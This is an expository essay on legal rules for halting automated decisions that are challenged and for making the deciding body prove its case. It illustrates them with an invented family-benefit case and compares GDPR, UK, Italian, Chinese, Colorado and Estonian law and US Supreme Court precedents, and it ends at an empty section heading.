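# Halting automated decisions on challenge and making the decision-maker prove its case

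## What it means to halt an automated decision and to shift the burden of proof

Public agencies and companies use computer systems to stop benefits, issue fines, refuse loans and close accounts. An *automated decision* is a decision about a person that a computer system makes without meaningful human involvement before it goes out. The *deciding body* is the agency or company in whose name the system decides. When the person disputes the decision, the law must determine whether it takes effect before a human has checked it, and who must prove what.

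A *halt* is a legal bar on enforcing a decision for a set time or until a set event. Lawyers also call it a stay, or say that a challenge has suspensive effect. *Enforcement* means any step that gives the decision effect, such as stopping a payment, collecting a debt or closing an account. The *burden of proof* is the rule on who loses if the facts remain uncertain. Both devices are older than computers, and few laws combine them in full.

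### One decision under four rules

Take an invented case. A mother and her two small children receive a family benefit of 300 euros a month, which the law reserves for residents. The agency's computer system compares its benefit records with airline passenger records, finds three outward tickets and no return, and flags the family as having moved abroad. The mother says they visited a grandmother and came home by coach. She writes to the agency to say so, and her letter is a *challenge*: a statement by the affected person, in any accepted form, that the decision is wrong. The review takes five months, so by the end of it 1,500 euros are at stake. (British families on child benefit met a real version of this in 2025.)

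Suppose the reviewer cannot tell who is right. The airline record is genuine, but the coach company kept no names, the children are too young for school, and the landlord does not answer letters. The outcome then depends on which of four rules the legislature chose.

| Rule | Who lacks the money during the review | Who loses if the facts stay unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Enforce at once; the family must prove it stayed | The family | The family: the benefit stays stopped |
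| Enforce at once; the agency must prove the family left | The family | The agency: it resumes payment and owes 1,500 euros in arrears |
| Wait; the family must prove it stayed | The agency, which keeps paying | The family: the benefit ends, and the agency may reclaim 1,500 euros |
| Wait; the agency must prove the family left | The agency, which keeps paying | The agency: the benefit continues |

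The two devices are independent, and either one alone does rather little for the mother. If the decision is halted but she bears the burden of proof, she keeps receiving her 300 euros a month during the review, then loses the benefit and may have to repay everything the agency paid in the meantime. If the agency bears the burden but the decision is not halted, she wins after five months and collects her arrears. But if she fell behind on the rent in the second month, the arrears may come too late for her to keep the flat.

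The burden of proof matters only when the evidence leaves the question open. If the coach company had produced a passenger list, the mother would have won under all four rules, but under two of them she would still have gone five months without the money. The agency can also fairly object that, if the family really did leave, a halt means making five payments to people who have no right to them and now live where it can hardly recover the money.

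### Halts, confirmation and review

An *automatic halt* takes effect by law, without anyone having to grant it, so the mother's payments continue when her letter arrives. For a *halt on request*, she has to persuade an official or a court, which weighs the case before granting it. Making that request takes time, and probably advice, even though the halt is meant to give her time.

The halt also needs an end point, which is *human confirmation*, a decision by a person with authority to refuse the machine's result that it should take effect. Confirmation comes before enforcement, whereas a review examines a decision that the agency has already made and may have already enforced. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) describes how Australian administrative law separates these stages. Good practice there is to warn a person of a likely adverse decision and let her respond.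 After the decision, she receives notice of it and of how to seek review, and she can ask for a statement of reasons. A merits review can replace the decision with a fresh one, while a court can only examine whether the process was lawful and, if it was not, order the agency to decide again. The mother's coach ticket could spare her any loss at the warning stage but might not help her at all in court.

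A halt that depends on a challenge does not help a family that misses the letter. Requiring an official to confirm every decision can protect that family too. Such a rule needs a default for decisions that no official gets round to confirming. Under *lapse*, a decision ends automatically if nobody has confirmed it by the deadline.

Two ratios help describe how well a system of challenges is working. The *challenge rate* is the share of adverse decisions that people challenge, and the *overturn rate* is the share of challenged decisions that reviewers change. If the agency stops 10,000 family benefits, 1,000 families object and 600 of them succeed, the challenge rate is 10% and the overturn rate is 60%. Neither rate measures how many of the 9,000 families who did not object had also stayed in the country. Their not objecting is weak evidence that they agreed with the decision. Lyons and colleagues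 cite Sarah Myers West's survey of 519 social media users, 245 of whom had chosen not to appeal the removal of their content. Some did not know how to appeal, and some expected no reply.

### Proof, evidence and reasons

The *burden of producing evidence* is the duty to put forward evidence first, and it can fall on a different party than the burden of proof. A law might require the mother to offer some evidence of residence, such as a doctor's appointment, and then require the agency to prove that she moved. The *standard of proof* is how sure the reviewer must be, for example "more likely than not".

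The standard of proof affects how much it matters who bears the burden. Let *p* be the reviewer's probability that the family has moved, and *s* the probability that the standard requires. If the agency bears the burden, it may stop the benefit only when *p* is greater than *s*. If the family bears it, the benefit resumes only when 1 − *p* is greater than *s*. The two rules lead to different results only when *p* lies between 1 − *s* and *s*. Under the ordinary standard, "more likely than not", *s* is 0.5 and that range shrinks to an exact tie. At *s* = 0.75, it runs from 25% to 75%. Shifting the burden at the ordinary standard therefore changes almost nothing in theory, but it changes more in practice, because a party who bears the burden and has no records loses before anyone estimates probabilities. Many of the Australians who received Robodebt notices, which demanded repayment of welfare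 based on averaged income, were in that position.

A duty to give reasons is different from a burden of proof. The agency's letter may state that the family flew out on 20 February and that there is no record of a return. The mother then knows exactly why her benefit stopped, but she still has to find a way to show that she came back. Stewart (2026) makes the same distinction in *Beyond Explanation*, using the example of a person who learns that her risk score was 0.73. She has an explanation, but she cannot verify the score or produce counter-evidence.

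Technical explanations do not close this gap either. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) examines common methods that probe how a model's output changes when its inputs change. Combined with ordinary intuitions about what ought to matter, these methods can show that the model errs somewhere among cases similar to the person's own, but not that it erred in hers. The paper identifies three kinds of evidence that should overturn a decision by the decision-maker's own standards: incorrect data about the person, relevant facts that the system left out, and conflicting predictions from other models with equally good support. The missing coach journey might count as a relevant fact that the system left out. But Freiesleben and colleagues expect the individual to present this evidence, so the burden of proof stays with her, even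 though their scheme improves her chances of meeting it.

### Why automation raises the question

A programmer who misunderstands a rule can cause more errors than a caseworker who does, because the system repeats the mistake in every file the rule applies to until someone corrects the code. Danielle Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) reports that programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system between September 2004 and April 2007, and that the system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions. The state took two years to fix one rule, which denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that neither federal nor state law contained.

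Repetition also distorts the test American courts use to decide how much procedure the government owes a person. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a Supreme Court case, they weigh the person's interest, the probable benefit of an added safeguard and the government's interests, including the safeguard's cost. Suppose an expert would charge 30,000 euros to find the fault in the program that matched the airline tickets. Spending that much would be absurd if only one family's 1,500 euros were at stake. But if the same fault struck 1,000 families, finding it would protect 1.5 million euros, and copying the corrected program to the other 999 cases would cost almost nothing. Citron therefore argued that a calculation confined to a single hearing counts the whole cost of the safeguard but only a tiny fraction of its benefit. Repetition also makes a halt more expensive, however. If the matching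 program is usually right, waiting means making thousands of payments to families that have left.

Automation also makes it harder for people to see how the deciding body reached its result. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* (2024) lists obstacles such as opaque decision letters, vendors' trade secrets and the gap in resources between citizen and government. Houston teachers faced the trade-secret problem when their school district used a private company's scores to end contracts. They won in court because they had too little information to challenge the scores. Sometimes the agency does not understand the system either. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) describes how Arkansas replaced nurses' home assessments of disabled people with an algorithm, which reduced an amputee's care because he had no "foot problems". Officials admitted in court that they did not know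 how the system worked. The burden of proof determines who bears the consequences of that ignorance. The patient goes without care if he has to prove the error, whereas an agency that has to justify the cut must restore the hours or find out how its own system works.

Stewart collected 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions and compared people who obtained evidence about the system with people who did not. Among the disputes that had ended, people with at least partial access succeeded in 101 of 109, and people with none succeeded in 1 of 11. Stewart thinks the gap is almost certainly due to selection, since the disputes that reach a court or regulator are an unusual sample, so one cannot infer that access would have rescued the losing cases. Of the disputes without access, 17 of 28 were still running, compared with 31 of the 140 with access, and Stewart suspects that fights over evidence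 cause delay. This delay bears on halts because a body that has already enforced its decision can easily wait.

### The idea in legal scholarship

American welfare law has had a way to halt decisions since 1970, when the Supreme Court decided *Goldberg v. Kelly*. Under that ruling, welfare payments continue unless the agency follows due process to end them, according to Bellovin's slides, *Contestability*. Starting from this law, Citron found systems in California and Texas that had ended benefits without prior notice.

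Citron also considered the objection that people could sue for compensation afterwards. The Supreme Court had accepted a similar argument in *Parratt v. Taylor* (1981), where prison staff lost materials that a prisoner had ordered by post. The Court reasoned that the state could not hold a hearing before an accident it could not foresee. Citron replied that programming mistakes happen all the time, so agencies can foresee them and hear the person before acting. This is still a good argument for making enforcement wait, and it does not depend on American constitutional law.

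Her own remedies for individuals were more modest. She wanted systems to log the facts and rules behind each decision. She wanted hearing officers to be trained about people's tendency to trust computers, and to explain any reliance on the machine. She also wanted courts to count the benefits to future cases in the *Mathews* test. None of these remedies shifts the burden of proof. The mother would have a far better file at her hearing, but if the officer remained in doubt, the outcome would depend on the benefits programme's existing rule on who bears that burden.

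Not everyone accepted that a human decision is the right safeguard. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, observed that no jurisdiction had defined such a right precisely, and raised a right to a well-calibrated machine decision as an alternative. Citron's material lends support to that doubt. In Colorado, California and Texas, eligibility workers reviewed and finalised the computer's results, but vast numbers of errors still went through.

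By 2021 the discussion had split, and Calo and Citron had turned from the individual hearing to whether agencies' power is justified. They argued that legislatures delegate power to agencies because of their expertise and flexibility, and that an agency that cannot explain its own software has given up both. They recommended that agencies adopt technology only where it strengthens those qualities, and noted that other scholars and activists wanted a ban or moratorium. A moratorium stops a whole system, as the Arkansas court order did, so it is much broader than a halt on one disputed decision. The recommendation about choosing technology applies before there is any decision to dispute.

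In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argued that the United States should create a right to contest AI decisions, which European data protection law already contains. They sorted ways of contesting along two scales, one from precise rules to open standards and the other from procedure to substantive rights. A right to contest does not by itself determine when a decision takes effect or who bears the burden of proof, so the mother could have one under every row of the table. However, one of the processes they studied, the American law on disputed credit card bills, does include a halt. The law firm Troutman (2024) explains that the creditor should not collect the disputed charge while the dispute is open.

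Later proposals mostly aim to help the challenger. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems*, ask that a system be able to reproduce a disputed decision, that people be allowed to present relevant facts the system ignored, and that agencies keep an "off-ramp" for abandoning a system that people cannot effectively challenge. Emma Ziegler (Columbia Law Review, 2026) wants more information sharing and easier appeals for AI-assisted denials by the private insurers that run Medicare Advantage health plans. Stewart would let people test whether altered inputs change a system's result. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* calls for group rights to contest AI systems, which would help the 1,000 families with the same fault in their files more than having each send a separate letter.

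These reforms would make it easier for a person to show that an automated decision was wrong. Shifting the burden of proof goes further by requiring the deciding body to justify its decision, and the models for this come mostly from general law. *Case 6 Biased Fraud Detection Algorithm* (2026), for instance, discusses how a citizen in China might fight a discriminatory fraud-detection system and notes that the defending side bears the burden of proof in administrative litigation there.

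## What people can already demand when a machine decides

Laws on automated decisions usually give people a right to an explanation and to human review. A challenge does not stop enforcement under any of the six sets of rules compared in the table, so they offer drafters no ready-made provision for halting a decision. A country's general administrative law may still suspend a decision, whether or not a computer made it.

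| Rules | Must a human act before the decision takes effect? | Can the person demand a human afterwards? | Does a challenge halt enforcement? | Who must justify the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: General Data Protection Regulation | Yes, unless a contract, a law or explicit consent permits full automation | Yes for contract and consent; otherwise it depends on the authorising law | No, but the person can sometimes block the use of disputed data | The deciding body must justify its use of the data |
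| UK: Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | No, apart from tighter limits on sensitive data | Yes | No, with the same possibility of blocking data | The deciding body must explain the decision and justify its use of the data |
| Italy: Law 132/2025 and case law on public bodies | Yes, if the body uses AI | Yes | No | The public body must give reasons and make the algorithm understandable |
| China: two statutes of 2021 | Yes, for penalties that rest on electronic monitoring | Yes on paper | No | The agency, once the case is in court |
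| Colorado: Senate Bill 26-189, from 1 January 2027 | No | Yes, as far as commercially reasonable | No | The company must describe the decision and the system's part in it |
| Estonia: general administrative law | Only where software cannot safeguard a correct and fair result | Yes, through ordinary review | No | The authority must ensure that the decision is accurate |

### The European right to a human

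The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, binds agencies and companies. It calls the organisation that decides why and how personal data is used the *controller*. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores to lenders. The Court read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it, and held that a score counts as the decision when a lender draws strongly on it.

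There are three exceptions. A controller may fully automate a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. For contracts and consent, the person can obtain human intervention, express her view and contest the decision. For decisions that a law authorises, the GDPR requires only that this law contain "suitable measures" to protect her. Benefit and tax agencies mostly work under such laws, so the right of the mother with the airline tickets to human intervention depends on her national law. She would be fairly well protected in Germany. Ferrari Zumbini's *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process* reports that German procedural law allows full automation only where the authority has no discretion, and that officials must separately consider anything a party submits that the software cannot evaluate.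 They would therefore have to consider a coach ticket.

Article 22 of the GDPR does not specify when a human must step in, so a lender relying on the contract exception can refuse a loan today and offer human review next month. The EU's Platform Work Directive, by contrast, requires a human to make the decision to close a platform worker's account.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a new wording of Article 22 as part of its "digital omnibus", a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The right not to be subject to automated decisions would become a list of cases in which controllers may make them. The three exceptions would remain, but a company could use the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision. A rejected applicant can currently argue that a lender with loan officers does not need the machine, and the proposal would remove that argument.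 It would keep the right to human intervention afterwards, but it would not halt a decision when someone challenges it or set a rule on who must prove that the decision was right. The present Article 22 applies until the European Parliament and the Council of national governments adopt the proposal.

### Whether Articles 18 and 21 already add up to a halt

Articles 18 and 21 of the GDPR look much like the two devices a drafter would want, a halt on challenge and a burden of proof on the decision-maker. Under Article 18, a person who contests the accuracy of her data can have its processing restricted while the controller checks it. Under Article 21, she can object to the processing on grounds relating to her particular situation, and the controller must stop unless it demonstrates compelling legitimate grounds that override her interests. Article 18 also restricts the data while that objection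 is in dispute, so the controller has to make its case before the restriction ends.

Suppose the mother tries this, writing that the record of her emigration is wrong and that she objects to the agency's use of airline data. The records of her three outward tickets are accurate, so she has to challenge the accuracy of the conclusion the system drew from them. If her file contains the entry "resident abroad since 20 February", she can fairly call that a factual error. If it contains only a risk score, the agency can reply that a score is an assessment and that the system calculated it correctly.

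Her right to object under Article 21 depends on the agency's legal basis for using the data. She can object if the agency relies on its public task, as agencies often do, but not if it relies on a legal obligation. A company's customer is worse off because Article 21 covers processing based on the company's legitimate interests but not processing necessary for a contract, which is one of the main grounds on which Article 22 lets companies automate decisions. A customer whose bank relies on that ground can use only the argument about accuracy.

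The timing of her letter matters even more. While the restriction lasts, the agency may store the disputed data but may not otherwise use it without her consent, except for purposes such as legal claims and important public interests. If the letter arrives before the agency has stopped the benefit, the agency cannot act on the flag, and the restriction works much like a halt. If the payments have already ended, Article 18 does not oblige the agency to resume them, because withholding them requires no further use of the airline record. The agency could also invoke the exception for legal claims to demand repayment. It must respond to her request without undue delay and within a month, but it can extend this by two months for complex requests, by which time the family could be short 900 euros.

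Article 21 shifts the burden of proof to the agency, but only over its use of the data. The agency could meet that burden by demonstrating that residence checks protect public money and that it could not make them less intrusively. It would not have to show that this family left. Article 5(2) comes closer to requiring that, because it makes the controller responsible for demonstrating that it has followed the GDPR's principles, including accuracy. In a 2023 case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, the Court of Justice relied on Article 5(2) in requiring the controller to prove that its security had been adequate. An agency that cannot demonstrate the accuracy of "resident abroad" has therefore broken data protection law, but the mother does not get her benefit back, because the benefits programme has its own rule on the burden of proof.

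The agency also decides when the restriction ends. It does its own checking, need not assign a human to it, and only has to tell her before lifting the restriction. Article 23 allows national legislatures to limit all these rights for the sake of taxation or social security, the fields in which agencies automate most.

Articles 18 and 21 of the GDPR let people halt the use of their personal data and shift the burden of proof to the organisation using it. They come close to halting the decision itself only if the person disputes a fact and writes before the decision is enforced, and no exception applies. A drafter could build on these articles, but would have to apply the restriction to the decision's effects, require interrupted payments to resume, and make the agency prove the facts on which the entitlement depends.

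### A human after the decision in Britain

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced its Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. These let organisations automate significant decisions more freely than the EU text does, but organisations must give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

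The Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, explains these duties in its draft guidance, *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026). It describes human intervention as something a person asks for after the decision. The reviewer should have authority to change the result and consider the data the system used and any new evidence from the person. Spot checks by the organisation do not count, because the person does not initiate them. The organisation must act within one month, or up to three if the request is complex. The guidance does not tell organisations to suspend the decision in the meantime. It advises them to consider how far people can reverse or mitigate the effects within a certain time, but only as one factor in designing the channel for representations.

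Under the British rules, human involvement in a decision can also remove the right to demand human intervention afterwards. The ICO distinguishes intervention from *involvement*, which is a human's part in making the decision. If that involvement is meaningful, the decision is not solely automated, and the right does not apply. The EU text has the same structure. A caseworker who spends ten minutes on the mother's file before stopping her benefit may therefore deprive her of the right to a second human under data protection law. A statute that requires human confirmation before enforcement should state that a review remains available afterwards.

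### Countries where a human has to act first

Italy comes nearest to a general requirement that a human decide. Its Law 132 of September 2025 allows public bodies to use AI only to support their decisions and makes a person solely responsible for the outcome. Ferrari Zumbini reads this as ruling out fully automated acts by public authorities and requiring officials to check the output against the circumstances of the case, though she adds that its effect in practice remains to be seen. But the law regulates artificial intelligence, and a program that merely compares ticket records by fixed rules may not count as AI. Galetta and D'Ancona (2026) report in *Italy* that the country has no statutory definition of an automated administrative decision that would cover such a program. The general law on administrative procedure only directs authorities to use automated tools to become more efficient.

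For simpler software, the decisions of the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, matter more. They began with a 2015 recruitment plan that used an algorithm to assign teachers to schools. Some highly ranked teachers received posts far from home, while lower-ranked colleagues got their first choice. In 2019 the court accepted algorithms in principle but annulled the assignments, because the authority had not published the criteria and no human had meaningfully supervised the process. The court relied on Article 22 of the GDPR and demanded that a human be able to check, validate or refute the result. De Bellis, in *Automated Administrative Restrictive Decisions*, cites an Italian scholar who considers this a significant expansion of the European right, because the court did not carry over Article 22's exceptions. The teachers won some four years after the plan, and the court's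 principles would have helped them more if someone had been obliged to apply them before the assignments took effect.

Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 lets people demand an explanation of automated decisions that significantly affect them and refuse decisions made solely by automated means. It resembles Article 22 of the GDPR, but Ferrari Zumbini found no case in which a citizen had used the law to obtain information in court about a public authority's algorithm. She also recounts a case from 2022 in which human intervention in an automated system was itself the abuse. Officials in Henan province turned the health codes of hundreds of people who planned to protest over a financial scandal red, which prevented them from travelling.

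Article 41 of the Administrative Punishment Law, as revised in 2021, is more precise and more useful to a drafter. It applies when agencies use electronic equipment, such as traffic cameras, to record offences. The equipment must pass a legal and technical review, and the agency must then check whether each record is true, clear, complete and accurate. An agency that skips the check may not use the record as evidence for a penalty. Xixin Wang, who wrote the Chinese answer in Zußner and Wang's *Case 5* (2026), would extend this rule by analogy to a tax authority's fraud-detection system. The analogy seems reasonable, though the article covers monitoring equipment and penalties, and the mother's agency is ending a benefit. The rule also applies only before the agency imposes a penalty. After that, Article 73 of the same law keeps the penalty in force during a review or lawsuit unless another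 law provides otherwise.

Estonia encourages automation, but according to Ferrari Zumbini, officials remain responsible for the parameters they give the system, and a human must take over when the algorithm cannot safeguard values such as privacy or the correctness of the decision. Estonia's code of civil procedure allows automated payment orders only if a computer can verify the conditions for making them. The Estonian answer in Zußner and Wang offers this rule as a possible analogy for tax decisions, while De Bellis presents it as a fundamental requirement of administrative decision-making. Treating it as an analogy is safer, especially as Estonia is still reforming its administrative procedure law to add general rules on automation.

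The Estonian test is worth borrowing, even as an analogy. A computer can verify whether the mother bought a return flight but not whether she came back, because people also travel by coach. Under such a test, the agency could send her an automated enquiry, but only a human could stop the benefit.

### Colorado's review "to the extent commercially reasonable"

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it before similar laws could spread. Mayer Brown's *Colorado Enacts New ADMT Law Replacing Colorado AI Act* (2026) reports that Governor Jared Polis signed the new act on 14 May 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new act covers decisions on education, jobs, housing, credit, insurance, health care and essential public services.

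The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* avoids the British problem with human involvement because it applies whenever a system's output "materially influences" such a decision, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The applicant can therefore ask for another human to review the decision even if an employee made it. The act also defines *meaningful human review* in unusually concrete terms. The reviewer must be trained, have authority to approve, modify or override the decision, consider the available relevant primary evidence, and not default to the system's output. She must also have enough information to understand the system's purpose, its limitations and the main factors behind the output, but this need not include the source code.

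The right itself is much weaker than this definition. The company must provide the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". It has thirty days after an adverse decision to send a description of the decision and the system's role in it. The section that creates the right to review sets no deadline for the reviewer and does not suspend the decision, so a tenant could lose a flat to another applicant before the explanation arrives. People can have incorrect data corrected, but the act expressly excludes opinions, predictions and scores, so they cannot make the argument that was at least open to the mother under Article 18. The attorney general enforces the act, and individuals cannot sue under it.

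Her case might fall outside the Colorado act. The act defines the party with these duties as a person "doing business in Colorado", which describes a company more naturally than a state agency, even though the act covers decisions about public benefits. It also excludes activities relating to fraud-prevention technologies, "including" identity verification, monitoring and reporting controls required by law. One can read the closing words as limiting the exclusion to legally required controls. If the exclusion is broader, an organisation could label its matching program a fraud tool and owe no review. Anyone who copies the act should rewrite this exclusion, because many of the decisions people most need to halt come from fraud detection.

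Colorado's attorney general must adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027 and published a first draft on 11 August 2026. Byte Back (2026), a law blog, says the draft set standards for when AI "materially influences" a decision and for what the review requires. The Colorado Department of Law (2026) says the draft also lists factors for judging whether a review is commercially reasonable, which may matter more than anything else in the rules. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado releases proposed rulebook for AI assisted hiring and employment decisions* notes that regulators asked the public to choose between two tests for which tools the law covers, and that the choice would determine whether some common recruiting tools are included.

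Two days before the hearing of 26 October, Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, proposed something closer to a halt. Her filing, summarised in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, responded to an interim draft of 6 October and asked for protection against avoidable harm while a review is pending. She presented this as an addition to the draft and did not argue that the act already requires it.

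### Eleven legal systems and the same invented cases

Statutes don't specify much of what happens when someone complains. To compare this across countries, a group of Italian universities asked national experts about the same hypothetical cases. *Automated Administrative Decisions and Comparative Studies* (Ferrari Zumbini, 2026) describes the method, which comes from research on European private law. The team wrote six general questions and seven cases, discussed them with the experts in Rome in April 2024, and then changed every case so that it could arise in all eleven jurisdictions: Austria, Estonia, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, the UK, China, the United States and the EU itself.

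The results are the experts' predictions of what authorities and courts would do, so they may overrate legal systems in which good rules go unused. The experts finished their reports at the end of 2024, and only those on Italy and the United States were updated later. The British answers therefore predate the Act of 2025.

In the most relevant case, a data-mining program sends Mrs Lupin a demand for extra tax and a penalty for fraud. Her income and tax were the same as the year before, and the authority gives no reason except the algorithm. The experts on Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, the UK and the EU expected a court to annul the demand for lack of reasons, while elsewhere, as De Bellis explains, the outcome depended more on evidence. Experts reached much the same view in two other cases, a refused pandemic bonus and a refused licence for a newspaper kiosk. Nearly everywhere, an authority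 acts unlawfully if it merely cites the machine's answer.

The systems differ on whether the authority can supply missing reasons later. English law allows it to do so during litigation, as does American law to some extent. Italian and Spanish courts would annul the decision even then. A Dutch court can let the authority correct its reasoning during the appeal. Allowing late reasons disadvantages people already living with the decision, because the authority can enforce it first and work out a justification if they sue.

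In France, Germany and the Netherlands, a tax case can go to court only after internal review, in which the authority reconsiders its own decision. British claimants must also ask the authority to reconsider. Internal review is optional in China, and in Austria the tax authority cannot review the decision at all. De Bellis sees these reviews as the stage where a human explains and corrects what the computer did. That seems right, and Dutch scholars value the compulsory stage because it can reveal a faulty program early. But it also delays access to a judge, and the French authority has six months to answer. The study's questions about Mrs Lupin covered reasons, review and court orders, but not whether she must pay in the meantime.

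Courts have different powers over a disputed tax demand. German, French and Austrian tax courts can set the correct amount themselves. A British court would make the demand void from the start but leave the authority to decide again, and the EU and Dutch courts would generally also send the matter back to the authority. A drafter who relies on courts that send decisions back should consider whether the authority may run the same program again.

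Some people may have no decision they can challenge. In one case, a website tells a restaurant owner that she is ineligible for a bonus and does not let her amend her application. Conticelli reports in *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals* that the case was based on real events in Amsterdam, where the authority at first denied that such an on-screen message was a decision, and the District Court corrected it. A similar problem arose with a hypothetical police system that flags a tattooed football fan as a likely hooligan, sends him a warning and later bans him. The German and Dutch experts thought he could challenge the warning, but in China and before the EU courts he would have to wait for the ban. A rule that halts decisions when people challenge them needs to define what they can challenge, and it should include on-screen refusals and warnings with consequences.

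The chapters differ somewhat on how much automation the law permits. De Bellis concludes that most of the systems prohibit fully automated decisions. Ferrari Zumbini describes a wider range, from Germany's narrow permission to Estonia's enthusiasm, with the position in Austria and Spain still in dispute. Part of the difficulty is that legislatures can formally satisfy a requirement for human involvement without involving a person. Austrian procedural law requires an authorised official to approve written decisions, but federal tax law treats an automated decision as approved because it came from the authority's computer system.

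Austria nevertheless comes closest in the comparison to letting people halt an automated decision. According to Ferrari Zumbini, a person there must be able to intervene before an automated procedure ends, suspend it if a problem arises, and have a human make the assessment instead. The suspension takes place before the authority completes the decision, so there are no effects to undo. But it helps only people who know that the procedure is running, and Mrs Lupin first heard of hers when the demand arrived.

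## Deciding whether enforcement should wait

Whoever writes the rule has to decide whether it is worse to stop money a family is owed or to pay money it is not owed. Families in both situations get the same letter, and when it goes out, nobody knows which of them are owed the money.

### Reasons to wait

Arrears cannot restore everything people lose while payments are stopped, such as the mother's flat. But a family with savings can wait for a late payment without lasting harm, and granting everyone a halt spends public money on people who could have managed without it. An agency could check each family's savings before granting a halt, but that might take as long as finding out whether the family had moved. It is more practical to choose by type of decision, granting halts for benefits people live on but not for small tax refunds.

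Waiting also gives the agency time to notice its own mistakes. This matters more when a program makes them, because it can repeat the same mistake in many cases. Suppose 1,000 families get the same wrong letter on a Monday. By Friday, many parents have called to explain that they came home by coach, and the agency can correct the program before any payments stop. A trial run on a few hundred cases would often find the same fault for less money, but it can miss a fault that affects only a small group.

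Continuing payments during a challenge also shifts the cost of delay from the family to the agency. This gives the agency more reason to avoid delays and false alarms, though how much more is hard to say. Officials do not lose their own money, and an overworked office might respond by confirming every flag without reviewing it. The argument is more convincing for a company, because mistaken payments reduce its profit.

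### Reasons to enforce at once

An agency may never recover what it pays to a family that has moved abroad, but a legislature can limit this loss. For example, cutting the wait from five months to one reduces the sum at risk from 1,500 euros to 300.

Some delays endanger other people. An inspector who finds rotten food in a warehouse should not have to leave it on sale while the owner objects, so any general halt needs an exception for danger. An exception for suspected fraud is much harder to word. When a program matches benefit records with airline records, everyone it flags is suspected of fraud, so the mother would lose the halt because of the flag she is disputing. The exception should require some evidence besides the flag, such as a forged document.

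A halt also gives people with no case a reason to object. If a letter is enough to keep the payments coming, a family that has moved to Spain can write one too, and the agency will need staff to answer it. A drafter can weaken that incentive by keeping the halt short, asking the person to say what is wrong with the decision, and requiring repayment from those who lose. But the threat of repayment also deters people like the mother, who cannot predict whether a reviewer will accept a coach ticket.

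### Where the US Supreme Court drew the line

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), twenty New Yorkers challenged how officials ended public assistance. When they sued, officials could end it without prior notice or a hearing. The city then introduced a procedure that was fairly careful by the standards of many automated systems. A caseworker had to discuss any doubts with the recipient, and a supervisor had to agree that aid should end. The recipient then had seven days to ask a higher official to review the file and a written statement. A full hearing with witnesses came only after payments had stopped. State rules required that hearing within ten working days and a decision within another twelve, but the parties conceded in court that officials did not meet those deadlines.

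The Court held that the hearing had to come before benefits were stopped. Welfare pays for food, clothing, housing and medical care, so stopping it during a dispute may deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits". The Court added that someone preoccupied with finding food is less able to fight the welfare bureaucracy. Enforcing the decision during the dispute therefore also weakens the challenge, and later back payments cannot undo either harm. The state also had an interest in not cutting off eligible people, and this interest and the recipient's together outweighed the state's concern about cost.

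The required hearing was less than a trial. The city had to give the recipient notice with reasons, a chance to speak and confront adverse witnesses, and an impartial decision-maker who had not taken part in the decision under review. It did not have to supply a lawyer.

The Court limited this reasoning to people who depend on the payments. It thought a contractor on a government blacklist, a dismissed official or a taxpayer refused an exemption would not usually be in the same desperate position. It also acknowledged that agencies may act first where delay threatens the public, and cited earlier cases on the seizure of spoiled food and mislabelled vitamins.

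Six years later, in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a disabled worker asked for the same kind of hearing and lost. Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 he filled in a questionnaire, and the state agency obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant. It wrote to him that his disability appeared to have ended, gave its reasons and offered him time to send more evidence. He replied that the agency had misdescribed part of his condition and already had enough evidence of his disability. The agency ended his benefits. He could have asked it to reconsider and later had a full hearing, with back payments if he won, but he wanted the hearing before his benefits ended.

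The Court applied the three-factor test that Citron later criticised, weighing Eldridge's interest, the risk of a mistake together with the probable value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest. Disability benefits did not depend on financial need, so the Court thought that Eldridge probably needed the money less than a welfare recipient did. That assumption did not fit Eldridge well, since his family, according to Justice Brennan's dissent, lost its home to foreclosure and its furniture to repossession after the benefits stopped. The Court also thought a hearing would add little, because the decision usually depended on specialists' medical reports, which a claimant can answer in writing. It concluded that hearings on demand for everyone would cost too much for what they achieved.

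*Mathews* is a weaker argument against waiting than its result suggests. The Court allowed the agency to stop Eldridge's payments before a hearing, but by then he had been given the agency's reasons, access to its evidence and a chance to reply. An agency that stops payments on the day it posts the letter offers less than the procedure the Court approved. The ruling also did not change the burden of proof, so a disabled worker had to keep showing that he could not work, whenever the hearing took place.

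The mother's case falls between the two. Like Eldridge, she does not have to be poor to receive her benefit. But the finding on whether she came home by coach depends largely on whether the reviewer believes her, and a standard medical report cannot settle that. NCLEJ, an American group that litigates for people on low incomes, wrote on the fortieth anniversary of *Goldberg* that the holding remained good law but that many courts' sensibility had changed profoundly. The rules on continuing benefits during an appeal, covered in the next section, are a more dependable model for a drafter than a new balancing test in every case.

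### Comparing the two harms

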